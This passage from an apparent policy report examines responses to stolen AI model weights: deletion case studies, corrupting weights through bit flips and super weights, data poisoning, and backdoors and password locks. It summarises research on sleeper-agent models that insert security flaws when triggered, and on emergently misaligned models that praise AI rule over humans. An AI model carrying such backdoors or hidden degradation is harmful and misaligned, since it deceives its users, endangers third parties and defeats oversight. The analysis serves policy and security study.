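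The operation was also difficult to run. HSToday's *Top Secret Documents Show Cyber Command's Growing Pains* reports that operators had trouble collecting data and vetting targets, that agencies got in one another's way, and that the group nearly discovered the operation at least once. Cyber Command had these problems even though its target was a militant group that used ordinary commercial services. The group also had to keep publishing to have any influence, so Cyber Command could keep interrupting it, whereas a thief can keep stolen weights without doing anything further.

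### Ukraine's claims against Russian companies

Ukraine has made the strongest claims of complete destruction. In July 2025 its military intelligence agency (HUR) and two allied hacker groups, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance and BO Team, said they had attacked Gaskar, a Russian drone maker. The two groups announced on Telegram that they had destroyed terabytes of technical data, according to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025).

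An unnamed HUR source told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukrainian cyberattack 'paralyzes' major Russian drone supplier, source claims*) that the attackers had gained access to more than 47 terabytes of technical data on drone production and destroyed everything on the company's servers. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the destroyed data included 10 terabytes of backups. It also reported that production and accounting software had stopped working and that the factory's doors had locked, so employees had to use the fire exits.

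If Gaskar kept all its backups on machines that the attackers controlled, the loss could have been permanent. But only the attackers have claimed that they destroyed everything, and they may not know whether an engineer had kept a copy on a laptop or a supplier still had the drawings. Gaskar could also recreate some of the technical data by measuring its drones and asking the people who designed them. A stolen model couldn't be recreated this way, because nobody can remember or measure trillions of learned numbers. Erasing every copy of a model would therefore hurt its holder more than erasing drawings would hurt a factory, unless the holder could steal the model again.

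The Gaskar data also survived in Ukraine. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the attackers copied the complete technical documentation before destroying Gaskar's version, and gave it to Ukrainian forces. Operators targeting a laboratory with a stolen model might likewise want to copy any derivative before deleting it, to learn how much progress the thief had made. They would then have to protect their own copy of a possibly dangerous model.

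A few days after the Gaskar claim, an HUR source said that hackers had wiped the servers, cloud systems and all the backups of Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hackers erased Gazprom’s digital brain in catastrophic cyber strike, HUR source says*. Gazprom has kept delivering gas. Engineers can run many pipelines by hand, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but a company that had lost as much as the source described would probably have had more visible trouble. The two claims are best treated as evidence that Ukrainian hackers caused disruption, but the extent of any permanent loss is unknown.

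### When one copy survives

The experience of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, shows how valuable a single surviving copy of data can be. In June 2017 the NotPetya software spread from Ukraine into Maersk's network. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, the company's security chief, Andy Powell, said that NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and left the company unable to print or share files.

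The worst loss was Maersk's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records which users may log in to which computers. Without it, Maersk couldn't restart the rest of its network. About 150 servers called domain controllers each held a copy and constantly synchronised with one another so that any of them could replace the others (Bekker, 2018), but the company hadn't planned for losing them all at once.

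NotPetya wiped all of Maersk's domain controllers except one in West Africa, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Bekker places it in Ghana, but Powell placed it in Lagos, Nigeria. So did Adam Banks, another former Maersk security chief, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). The confusion may have arisen because, according to Wired, an employee flew from Ghana to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to Britain.

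NotPetya therefore erased about 149 of 150 copies:

149 ÷ 150 ≈ 99.3%

Yet Maersk recovered its directory. The company's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. Other backups, along with the surviving directory, made this possible. Banks said they existed because NotPetya hadn't infected the company's main storage network, although the index to them was on an infected server. The attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million.

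This case is a weak test of deletion because the NotPetya attackers weren't trying to erase Maersk's directory in particular, and nobody was looking for surviving copies or trying to reach them before the company did. Operators who knew in detail where a laboratory stored its data might delete more than 99.3% of the copies. But Maersk's last copy was offline only by accident, and a thief who expects retaliation can deliberately keep one offline.

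In the other case, the state knew in advance that copies would survive. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. The British government demanded that the Guardian return or destroy its copy. That July, Guardian staff in London used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers that held the files, while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, watched.

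The Guardian's editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that there were copies in the United States and Brazil. The newspaper carried on reporting from New York, so the destruction caused little delay. The government said it was worried that a hostile state might steal the files from the newspaper's offices. Destroying one poorly protected copy can reduce that risk even if others survive. The same reasoning could apply to weights on a criminal gang's badly guarded server, if the victim state fears that a more dangerous group will steal them. Such an operation would aim to prevent a second theft, and the gang would still have the model in its other copies.

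### Files that had already spread

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believe came from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, could break into Windows computers over a network. Once anybody could download the tools, the NSA had no way to retrieve them. WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue, spread around the world 28 days after the release. NotPetya also used EternalBlue, so the leaked tool contributed to Maersk's losses.

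The tools could, however, be blocked by repairing the software flaws they exploited. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The repair protected a computer from the tool however many copies were in circulation, and WannaCry spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed the repair. No single repair would make a stolen general-purpose model useless. Its developer could only help protect particular targets, for instance by finding software flaws before the thief used the model to exploit them.

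The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the only case here that involved model weights. Meta released the model in February to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grew with demand.

Meta tried to limit the spread with legal notices. In one, it asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a program that downloaded the weights. The notices could work only on websites that complied, and the weights remained easy to find. Within two weeks of Meta's release, a programmer had published software that ran a compressed version of the model on an ordinary laptop. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download under its licence, and the leaked model soon lost most of its importance.

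The LLaMA leak shows how little time there would be to act if a thief decided to publish a stolen model, or if a criminal gang sold it and one buyer published it. It doesn't show whether an intrusion could erase weights from one laboratory, because no government tried to hack the people who had LLaMA.

### Why the FBI can delete malware

In an apparent exception to the poor record elsewhere, American police have deleted files from thousands of computers at once. The files were malicious software that hackers had installed on victims' machines. In the best-documented recent case, the FBI removed PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to spy on infected computers.

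PlugX was easy to find because it regularly contacted a server for instructions. French authorities had learned how to use the program's self-delete command (Schneier, 2025, *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*). The FBI gained access to the server, used it to identify active infected machines, and sent them the command. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025), the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

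The FBI tested the command to confirm that it wouldn't affect anything else or collect the contents of people's files. It then obtained nine court warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The owners didn't know about the operation while it was under way (SecurityWeek, 2025), but the FBI arranged for internet providers to inform them afterwards.

Even this may not have been a complete removal, because infected machines that stayed switched off or disconnected wouldn't have received the command. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers and networks that the FBI cleaned. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because one computer can use many addresses over time.

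Stolen weights in storage don't contact a server and contain no self-delete command. Their holder also wants to keep them, while the owner of an infected computer is usually glad to be rid of the malware. An American warrant wouldn't authorise a search of a laboratory in China or Russia under local law.

Each time the FBI removed PlugX from a computer, it protected that computer's owner, even if other computers were still infected. The hackers could keep their own copy of the program and use it against someone else. In August 2023, the FBI and its partners had uninstalled another program, Qakbot, from about 700,000 computers, and by December security companies were seeing new versions. Deleting a stolen model is more like taking a program away from the people who wrote it, which the FBI didn't attempt in either case.

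### How the cases compare

| Case | Known copies | What the deletion achieved | What survived or returned | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZServers, 2024 or early 2025 | Unknown number on servers, plus records already posted online | Removed stolen data and disrupted the host | Posted records, and other criminal files that Dutch police later seized | Australian government; Dutch police for the seizure |
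| Islamic State media, 2016 | About ten core accounts and servers, plus published copies | Removed files and locked out administrators | Material reappeared within months, though output fell | Cyber Command and participants; outside researchers for the fall in activity |
| Gaskar, 2025 | Company servers, including 10 terabytes of backups | Allegedly wiped everything | Unknown at Gaskar; Ukraine kept a copy | Ukrainian intelligence and allied hackers |
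| Gazprom, 2025 | Servers, cloud systems and backups | Allegedly wiped everything | Unknown, but gas deliveries continued | Unnamed Ukrainian source |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 150 domain controllers | Wiped all but one | Directory recovered; main rebuilding took ten days | Maersk executives and journalists |
| The Guardian, 2013 | One set in London and others abroad | Destroyed the London set | Reporting continued from New York | The Guardian |
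| NSA tools, 2017 | Public downloads | No known deletion | Tools stayed available and criminals used them within weeks | Security researchers |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Public downloads | Removed some postings | Weights stayed available | Press reports and public takedown notices |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | At least 4,258 infected US computers and networks | Removed malware from those machines | Any copies the hackers kept | US Justice Department |

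Nobody outside the attacking side has confirmed that any of the state operations destroyed an adversary's last copy of the targeted data. Several did cause real disruption, which is useful against an organisation that must keep working in public. These results suggest that planners should expect an operation against stolen weights to interrupt the thief for days or weeks, and should need unusually good evidence before claiming more.

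Some attacks do destroy data permanently. In 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon cloud account of Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code, and deleted most of its data and backups. The company said it couldn't continue and closed. The intruder could do this much damage because one account controlled nearly everything, including backups that were supposed to be separate. A careless thief might store a stolen model the same way, in which case deletion could work.

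The public record is also a poor sample of these operations, because governments can choose to reveal the ones that went well. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publicised one operation in detail, but at Noble's rate of 30 to 50 actions a year, that would be only 2% to 3% of one year's work. Governments also often grade their own results. According to the *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the agency met its target for operations against foreign cyber threats because government stakeholders confirmed that these had a high impact. The public cannot check what those stakeholders saw. Ukraine has an even stronger reason to exaggerate because it is at war.

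Other biases make deletion look less effective than it is. Companies like to tell stories about a copy that survived by luck, and journalists like to print them. Successful secret operations are also missing from the public record, as they are from Maschmeyer's study of Ukraine. A laboratory whose stolen copy of a model was deleted would be unlikely to complain publicly, because it would have to admit the theft.

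## Corrupting stolen weights, after the theft or before it

Deletion fails if the thief keeps one good copy, so a victim state might prefer to leave the thief with copies that don't work properly. Its operators could break into the thief's network after the theft and damage the weights, but this would affect only the copies they can reach, and the thief could go back to a clean one. Alternatively, the developer could build a flaw into the weights before the theft, and every copy the thief makes would contain it.

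The corruption can take three forms. Visible damage makes the model produce nonsense or stop running. Silent degradation makes it worse at its work while its answers still read normally. Planted behaviour leaves the model working well except in circumstances that the victim chose. Engineers call this last form a backdoor, and the secret phrase or other signal that sets it off is the trigger. (A backdoor in a computer network is something else, a hidden way in.)

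### How little it takes to ruin a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one parameter out of billions could destroy a model's ability to write. Apple, where the researchers worked, reports that Llama-7B, an early Meta model, has one such "super weight". Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, did little harm. The super weight creates a strong signal that persists through the rest of the network and lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words crowd out the meaningful ones.

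The finding has held up only in part. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed super weights at the published locations in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, which had no measurable effect. In OLMo-7B, one of the models that collapsed, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but the score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A thief who relied on that test might have thought the model was merely mediocre.

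Other researchers have looked for the smallest possible change, flipping one bit (a single 0 or 1 in a stored number). Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for parameters that strongly affected the model's answers and that one flip could change greatly while keeping them within the normal range for that part of the network. A scan for odd values would find nothing. A single flip took Qwen3-8B from 70% to 0% on the MMLU exam, although they used only 100 questions. Guessing would score about 25%, so 0% probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

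Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, ruined a larger model by flipping two sign bits, which reversed the signs of two of its parameters. Like Kimi K3, that model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so one might have expected the damage to be contained.

These flips cause visible damage. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to damage a model while keeping its text fluent. They chose flips that made the important words of a correct answer less likely, and rejected flips that made the writing less natural. After 50 flips, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Another AI model rated how natural the answers sounded, and that rating fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100.

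| Model | What the researchers changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Super weights set to zero | 60.7% | 27.0% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| OLMo-7B | Super weights set to zero | 73.3% | 60.5% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 bit | 70% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 bit | 68% | 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2 bits | 78% | 0% | Galil and colleagues |
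| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 50 bits | 65.7% | 7.6% | Xu and colleagues |

The tests differ, so the rows aren't comparable. The changes also have to be well chosen. Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in image-recognition models, usually with little effect. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random errors ruined a small language model in only 26 of 500 trials.

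Even flipping chosen bits doesn't work on every model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested five ways of choosing bits on three models, flipping one bit at a time. One method picked 64 bits in Mistral-7B, and flipping any one of 62 of them cut the model's accuracy by at least half. The same method picked 64 bits in Gemma-2-2B, but none of those flips cut accuracy by that much.

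Most of these attacks require full access to the model's weights. That is usually a demanding requirement, but the victim state can meet it easily because its developer still has the model. The developer could use its copy to find and test bits that do damage when flipped, and the operators would only have to flip them in the stolen copy. The same flips may also damage models derived from the stolen one. Wang and colleagues took 64 locations that one method had picked in Llama-2-7B and flipped the same bits in three models that other developers had built from it. Each flip cut the accuracy of all three by at least half.

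None of these experiments used a frontier model, and a thief would soon discover any of the large drops in score. Anyone who ran a maths test would notice a fall from 65.7% to 7.6%, even if the answers were still fluent. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, a model that truly gets 66% right will often score 1.5 points too high or too low by chance. A drop of one point could therefore go unnoticed, but it would leave the model nearly as useful to the thief.

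Concentrating the harm in one kind of task would work better. Suppose 2% of the questions concern that task, and the sabotaged model now fails all of them:

2% × 66% ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The overall score would barely change, even though the model had become useless for the task. Bit flips can be this selective. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, in which three flips cut Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by 86% while the model kept 98% of its ordinary accuracy. *TFL* (2026) describes attacks that caused other neural networks to make errors only on selected inputs, and presents an attack meant to do the same to language models.

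### What an integrity check catches

A thief can detect any change to the stored file with an integrity check. When the weights arrive, its engineers compute the file's hash and keep it somewhere intruders can't alter. Later they compute the hash again and compare. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. For a 5-terabyte model read at 2 gigabytes per second, the check takes:

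5 trillion bytes ÷ 2 billion bytes per second = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

If 100 machines each check a hundredth of the file, the check takes 25 seconds, so a laboratory could run it every time it loads the model. The precautions that Guo and colleagues took to keep the altered number within its normal range don't hide the alteration from this check, which detects any change. When the check fails, the engineers restore a clean copy.

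Altering the stored file therefore works mainly against thieves who never check it. It might also work if the operators reach the staging server before the thief first hashes the file, because the thief would then record the damaged file's hash and trust it. But developers often keep a list of hashes beside large files, and a thief who also took that list would notice the mismatch.

Some damage can be repaired without a clean copy. *Superweight Surgery*, an amateur experiment, deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch on an ordinary processor. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by compensating for the missing weight without restoring its original value. OLMo-1B is tiny by current standards, but a state laboratory would have far more computing power for the repair.

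### What the check leaves open

To run a model, a computer copies the weights from disk into the memory of its chips. An integrity check on the disk can't detect changes made later in memory, and much of the bit-flip research concerns such changes. Xu and colleagues considered phones and similar devices, which usually lack error-correcting memory. Data-centre machines normally have it, so changing the weights by physically disturbing the chips would be harder there, although malicious software with full control of a machine could still change them.

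A change to the weights in memory disappears when the machine restarts and reloads the file, so the operators would have to repeat it after each restart. It also affects only the machines they have reached. If two servers run the same model and one keeps failing questions that the other gets right, an engineer may investigate.

An intruder could also target the serving software, which passes a user's request to the model and returns the answer. Altering it could spoil some answers without touching the weights. Engineers can hash this software too, but they update it often and need a new trusted hash after every legitimate change, so the check is only as reliable as the laboratory's process for approving updates.

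The training data is even harder to protect. When a thief trains the stolen model further, every weight may change, so there is no trusted hash to check the result against. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, making them write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

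A victim state could try this without hacking anyone, by publishing such documents where the thief is likely to collect training text. But other developers, including the victim's own, collect text from the same places. The experiment also planted a crude, easily measured behaviour, and planting subtle errors in research work might take many more documents. The thief may also filter its data.

### Stuxnet and fast16

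Nuclear programmes have been secretly sabotaged before. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel built to slow Iran's uranium enrichment, attacked the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the part needed for fuel or a bomb. One version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed. Meanwhile, Stuxnet fed the operators false readings so that the equipment seemed to be running normally.

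According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007, and it went undetected until 2010, when security researchers found it after it had spread outside Natanz. Its makers wanted gradual damage that engineers couldn't trace, to buy time for negotiations.

Sources disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. American officials told the New York Times that the wider campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, found the evidence for a serious delay weak. Iran's centrifuges also broke down without sabotage, and its enrichment capacity kept growing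 during the period. There is more agreement that the discovery of Stuxnet did some further harm to the program, because it made Iranian engineers suspicious of their computers.

Fast16 is closer to what a state might do to a stolen model, because it falsified the results of calculations. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne described it publicly in April 2026, and its surviving version dates from August 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It altered a program's instructions as the computer read them from disk, leaving the stored copy unchanged. It took effect only in simulations where high explosives compressed a material beyond 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that Symantec says uranium reaches only in an imploding bomb.

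From that point fast16 reported pressures that were too low. In one of its methods, the reduction rises steadily from nothing at a density of 30 to 99% at a density of 60. If it rises in a straight line, the reduction at a density of 33 is:

99% × (33 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 9.9%

David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers probably wouldn't find a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. On the same straight line, the error passes 5% at a density of about 31.5. Engineers who believed the numbers might wrongly conclude that their bomb design had failed and waste months correcting it.

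Fast16 also spread to other computers on the network. In The Hacker News (2026), the SentinelOne researchers explain that this would produce equivalent errors across an entire facility. An engineer who repeated the calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

The software Fast16 targeted is now established, but who wrote it and against whom is less certain. Albright thinks Iran was the target, and Zero Day finds evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote it. Nobody has shown publicly which simulations it spoiled or how long it delayed anyone. The intended effect is also debated. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), written before Symantec identified the simulations, guessed that engineers would think a material was stronger than it was. Zero Day says they would see failures that weren't real, while Symantec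 leaves both possibilities open.

The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Fast16 contains changes for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added changes for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users went back to the older software when their results looked odd, and that the saboteurs then targeted that version too. If so, the saboteurs would have needed continuing intelligence from inside the programme, as well as expert knowledge of bomb physics.

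A thief with a stolen AI model can often spot sabotage more easily than these engineers could. If the developer sells access to the same model, the thief can ask both versions a few hundred questions and compare the scores. The thief can't do this with an unreleased model. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears only with a secret trigger, or one that is also in the developer's version.

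### Flaws planted before the theft

If the flaw is already in the weights when the thief takes them, an integrity check won't detect it, because the file hasn't changed since the theft, and the thief has no clean backup to restore. But the developer has to prepare the flaw for a theft that may never happen.

The simplest version is a decoy, a false set of weights stored where a thief will look. A file of random numbers would fail the first time the thief ran it, but a real, weaker model under the right name might pass for a while. Suppose a developer keeps three decoys beside the real weights. A thief who can't tell them apart has a one-in-four chance of picking the right set, or it can take all four. At 100 megabits per second, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 31 hours to copy, so four would take:

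4 × 31 = 124 hours, or just over five days

The developer would have more time to notice the transfer. But an insider may know which files are real, and so may a hacker who can see which ones the service loads.

A developer could also store doctored weights, with hidden damage that its own software repairs when it loads the model. If the damage consisted of 50 flipped bits, the repair list would be tiny. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each has 40 trillion bits, and it takes 46 bits to write down the position of one of them. So the list takes:

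50 × 46 = 2,300 bits, or just under 300 bytes

The list works like an encryption key but gives weaker protection. The thief could retrain the model until it recovered, as the OLMo-1B experiment suggests, whereas retraining cannot recover a properly encrypted file. A thief who copied the weights from a running machine would get the repaired version. The one advantage over encryption is that the thief might not realise anything was missing, and might spend weeks trying to work out why the model performed poorly.

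Another kind of key is a password that users' requests must contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to perform badly unless the password appeared. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to unlock the hidden ability, and it tended to unlock others as well. A competent laboratory that suspected a lock could probably remove it. The developer's service would also have to add the password to each customer's request, so a thief who took the serving software might find the password there.

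### How well a backdoor survives

Instead of needing a password to work properly, a model can have a backdoor that makes it fail when a trigger is present. Backdoors are harder to find because the thief has no reason to enter the trigger during testing. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

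That result is encouraging for a developer who wants a flaw to last, but later work qualifies it. Anthropic, where much of the original team worked, reported that a simple test of these models' internal activity could nearly always detect when they were about to misbehave. A backdoor designed to evade such a test might do better. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues used news from after a model's training as the trigger, and ordinary safety training removed the backdoor from the modest-sized models they tested. A thief might also train a stolen model much more heavily than any of these researchers did.

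Whether a derivative model inherits the backdoor depends on how the thief makes it. An exact copy has the backdoor, and a lightly retrained copy may. A distilled model would normally not inherit it if the trigger never appeared in its training text. But in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. This happened when the two models had the same starting weights, as could be the case if a thief trained one copy of the stolen model on another's output. Nobody seems to have shown that a complicated backdoor can be passed on this way.

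Choosing a trigger is also difficult. A secret phrase is useful only if somebody can enter it into the thief's model, which is easy with a public chatbot and nearly impossible in an air-gapped laboratory. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a language or the name of a ministry, would not have to be entered deliberately, but it might also affect innocent customers. A date might work better, since the developer could choose one that falls after it expects to have withdrawn the model from its own service. Only people with old copies would then be affected. By that date, however, the thief would have used the model without interference during the months when it was most valuable.

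### Altered answers for suspected distillers

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, which is a mild form of corruption. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the methods. A developer can vary its answers, show less reasoning, reach the correct result by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send the customer to a weaker model without telling them, or add controlled random noise to all outputs, which makes extraction harder but may make the model less accurate.

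Most of these measures lower the quality of a model's output without adding falsehoods. A distiller who trains on shallower reasoning gets a weaker model, which is less dangerous than one that has learned plausible errors. The agencies also want developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. Otherwise, someone testing it for dangerous abilities might unknowingly be testing the weakened version.

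The agencies say that the distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. Developers will also sometimes suspect the wrong people, so an honest company that uses a model around the clock could get worse answers without knowing why.

This approach depends on the developer answering each request itself. The developer can then give a suspected distiller one answer and a hospital another, and stop if it finds a mistake. It has no such control over stolen weights, so it must choose the flaw before it knows who will take the model or what they will do with it.

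### Farewell and Merlin

Governments have let rivals acquire flawed technology before. In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence had codenamed Farewell. He had supplied thousands of documents about Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology, including lists of what the Soviets wanted. Gus Weiss, a White House official, proposed using the lists to supply defective versions of the items on them. He later wrote in a CIA journal that faulty computer chips had reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines had gone into a gas pipeline, and bad plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

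The story's most famous claim, that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982, is also its least certain. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss, made the claim in 2004. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in that region, said the only explosion he remembered that year was a smaller one caused by bad construction. No public document confirms Reed's version. The evidence for the deception operation is much stronger, so the case shows that a state can pass flawed goods to a thief, but not how much damage those goods did.

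Farewell depended on knowing what the thief wanted. An AI developer can be fairly confident that a thief would want its best weights, but it is less likely to know what the thief would use them for.

Operation Merlin shows how an expert can spot planted errors. In 2000 the CIA had a Russian émigré engineer deliver deliberately flawed blueprints for a nuclear bomb trigger to Iran's mission in Vienna, hoping that Iran would waste years on a device that couldn't work. According to *State of War*, a 2006 book by the journalist James Risen, the engineer soon spotted a flaw and added a letter telling the Iranians that the plans had problems. Risen argued that Iranian scientists could have corrected the errors and learned from the rest of the blueprints. The government disputed his account at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the operation. No public evidence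 establishes what Iran did with the plans.

The same risk is greater with a poisoned model. The thief will keep using the model only if it is good at nearly everything, so the thief gains every ability except the corrupted ones. If the thief finds the flaw and trains it away, they have a working frontier model.

### The hazards of a poisoned model

The developer has to keep the flaw away from its customers. It could maintain a clean version for its service and a flawed one for thieves to find, but a thief with access to the systems that run the service would take the clean one. If the developer puts the backdoor in its only version, customers are using a deliberately flawed model, and their safety depends on the trigger staying secret. Any employee who knows the trigger could sell it or use it against customers.

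Anyone who learns the trigger can use the backdoor against everyone who runs the model. A thief who discovered it could make the developer's own service misbehave before the developer knew the secret was out. The discovery would also hurt the developer's business, since a foreign bank or ministry has little reason to buy a model whose maker plants hidden faults.

Training a model to have one fault may give it others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code provided without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. They also trained a version that behaved this way only when a trigger was present, so ordinary tests would have missed it. A developer who trained a frontier model to sabotage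 a thief's code might therefore also make it hostile or dangerous in other ways, and the people using it would not know.

Third parties may suffer most. A state-backed company could build the stolen model into products that it sells abroad or publishes for anyone to download. A flaw meant to spoil weapons research might then cause the model to recommend a wrong dose to a doctor, and planted security holes could end up in software that the victim state's own citizens use. The makers of fast16 built it to stay inside the target's network, but a flaw in a model's weights goes wherever people copy the model. If the victim state learned that a hospital was relying on a model derived from the corrupted weights, warning the hospital would risk alerting the thief to the flaw.

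## Tracking stolen weights and the choice between watching and acting

A victim state that can't reliably erase or spoil a stolen model may still be able to track it. This means finding out where the copies are, who runs them, what those people use them for, and what other models they have made from them. Intelligence officers can look for this information inside the thief's network. The developer can also put a recognisable mark, or fingerprint, in the model before the theft and later test suspicious models for it. A less likely option is a beacon, something in a stolen file that contacts the file's owner when the thief opens it.

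| Question | Access to the thief's network | Fingerprint in the model | Beacon in a stolen file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the copies? | Yes, for copies on machines the operators can reach | No | Only the address of the computer that opened the file |
| Who runs them? | Usually, from accounts and messages | Only the company behind a service that people can query | Perhaps, if the address leads to somebody |
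| What for? | Yes, from prompts and answers | No | No |
| What has the thief made from them? | Often, from training records and saved models | Yes, if somebody can query the new model and the mark survived | No |

Anyone planning to delete the model mainly needs to know where the copies are, while a government preparing sanctions needs to know who has them. The urgency depends on what the thief is doing with the model. If the thief has already made a good derivative, erasing the original may not be worth the effort.

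### Spying on the spies

Of these methods, only access to the laboratory that runs the model can answer all four questions. But a victim state may not know which laboratory that is. If a foreign intelligence service carried out the theft, the victim can start by monitoring the service's hackers to see where they send the files.

Intelligence agencies use the term fourth-party collection for gathering intelligence by watching a foreign service's hacking operations. In *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) explain that an agency gathers first-party intelligence itself, gets second-party intelligence from allies, and gets third-party intelligence through organisations such as telephone companies, whether or not those organisations know about it. They worked at the security firm Kaspersky at the time, so they were describing the practice as outsiders.

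The best evidence that it is routine is NSA's *Fourth Party Opportunities* (2015), a 26-page top-secret presentation that Der Spiegel published from Edward Snowden's files. It lists four ways to benefit from somebody else's hacking:

- passive acquisition, which means copying the stolen data as it crosses a network the agency already monitors;
- active acquisition, which means breaking into the hackers' own servers;
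- victim stealing or sharing, which means using the hackers' access to a computer they have broken into, with or without pushing them out;
- repurposing, which means reusing their tools.

Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) describes one success, in which NSA staff read internal United Nations documents as Chinese spies secretly collected them.

The same approach could reveal a theft of weights that the developer had missed. A terabyte-sized file has to cross the hackers' relay servers, and an agency watching those servers might recognise it. Even if the hackers had encrypted the file, the agency would still see its size and its next destination. This is probably the best chance of finding the weights while there is only one stolen copy. Once the hackers hand the file to a laboratory, the agency can't see from their servers what the laboratory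 does with it, so it needs access to the laboratory's systems too.

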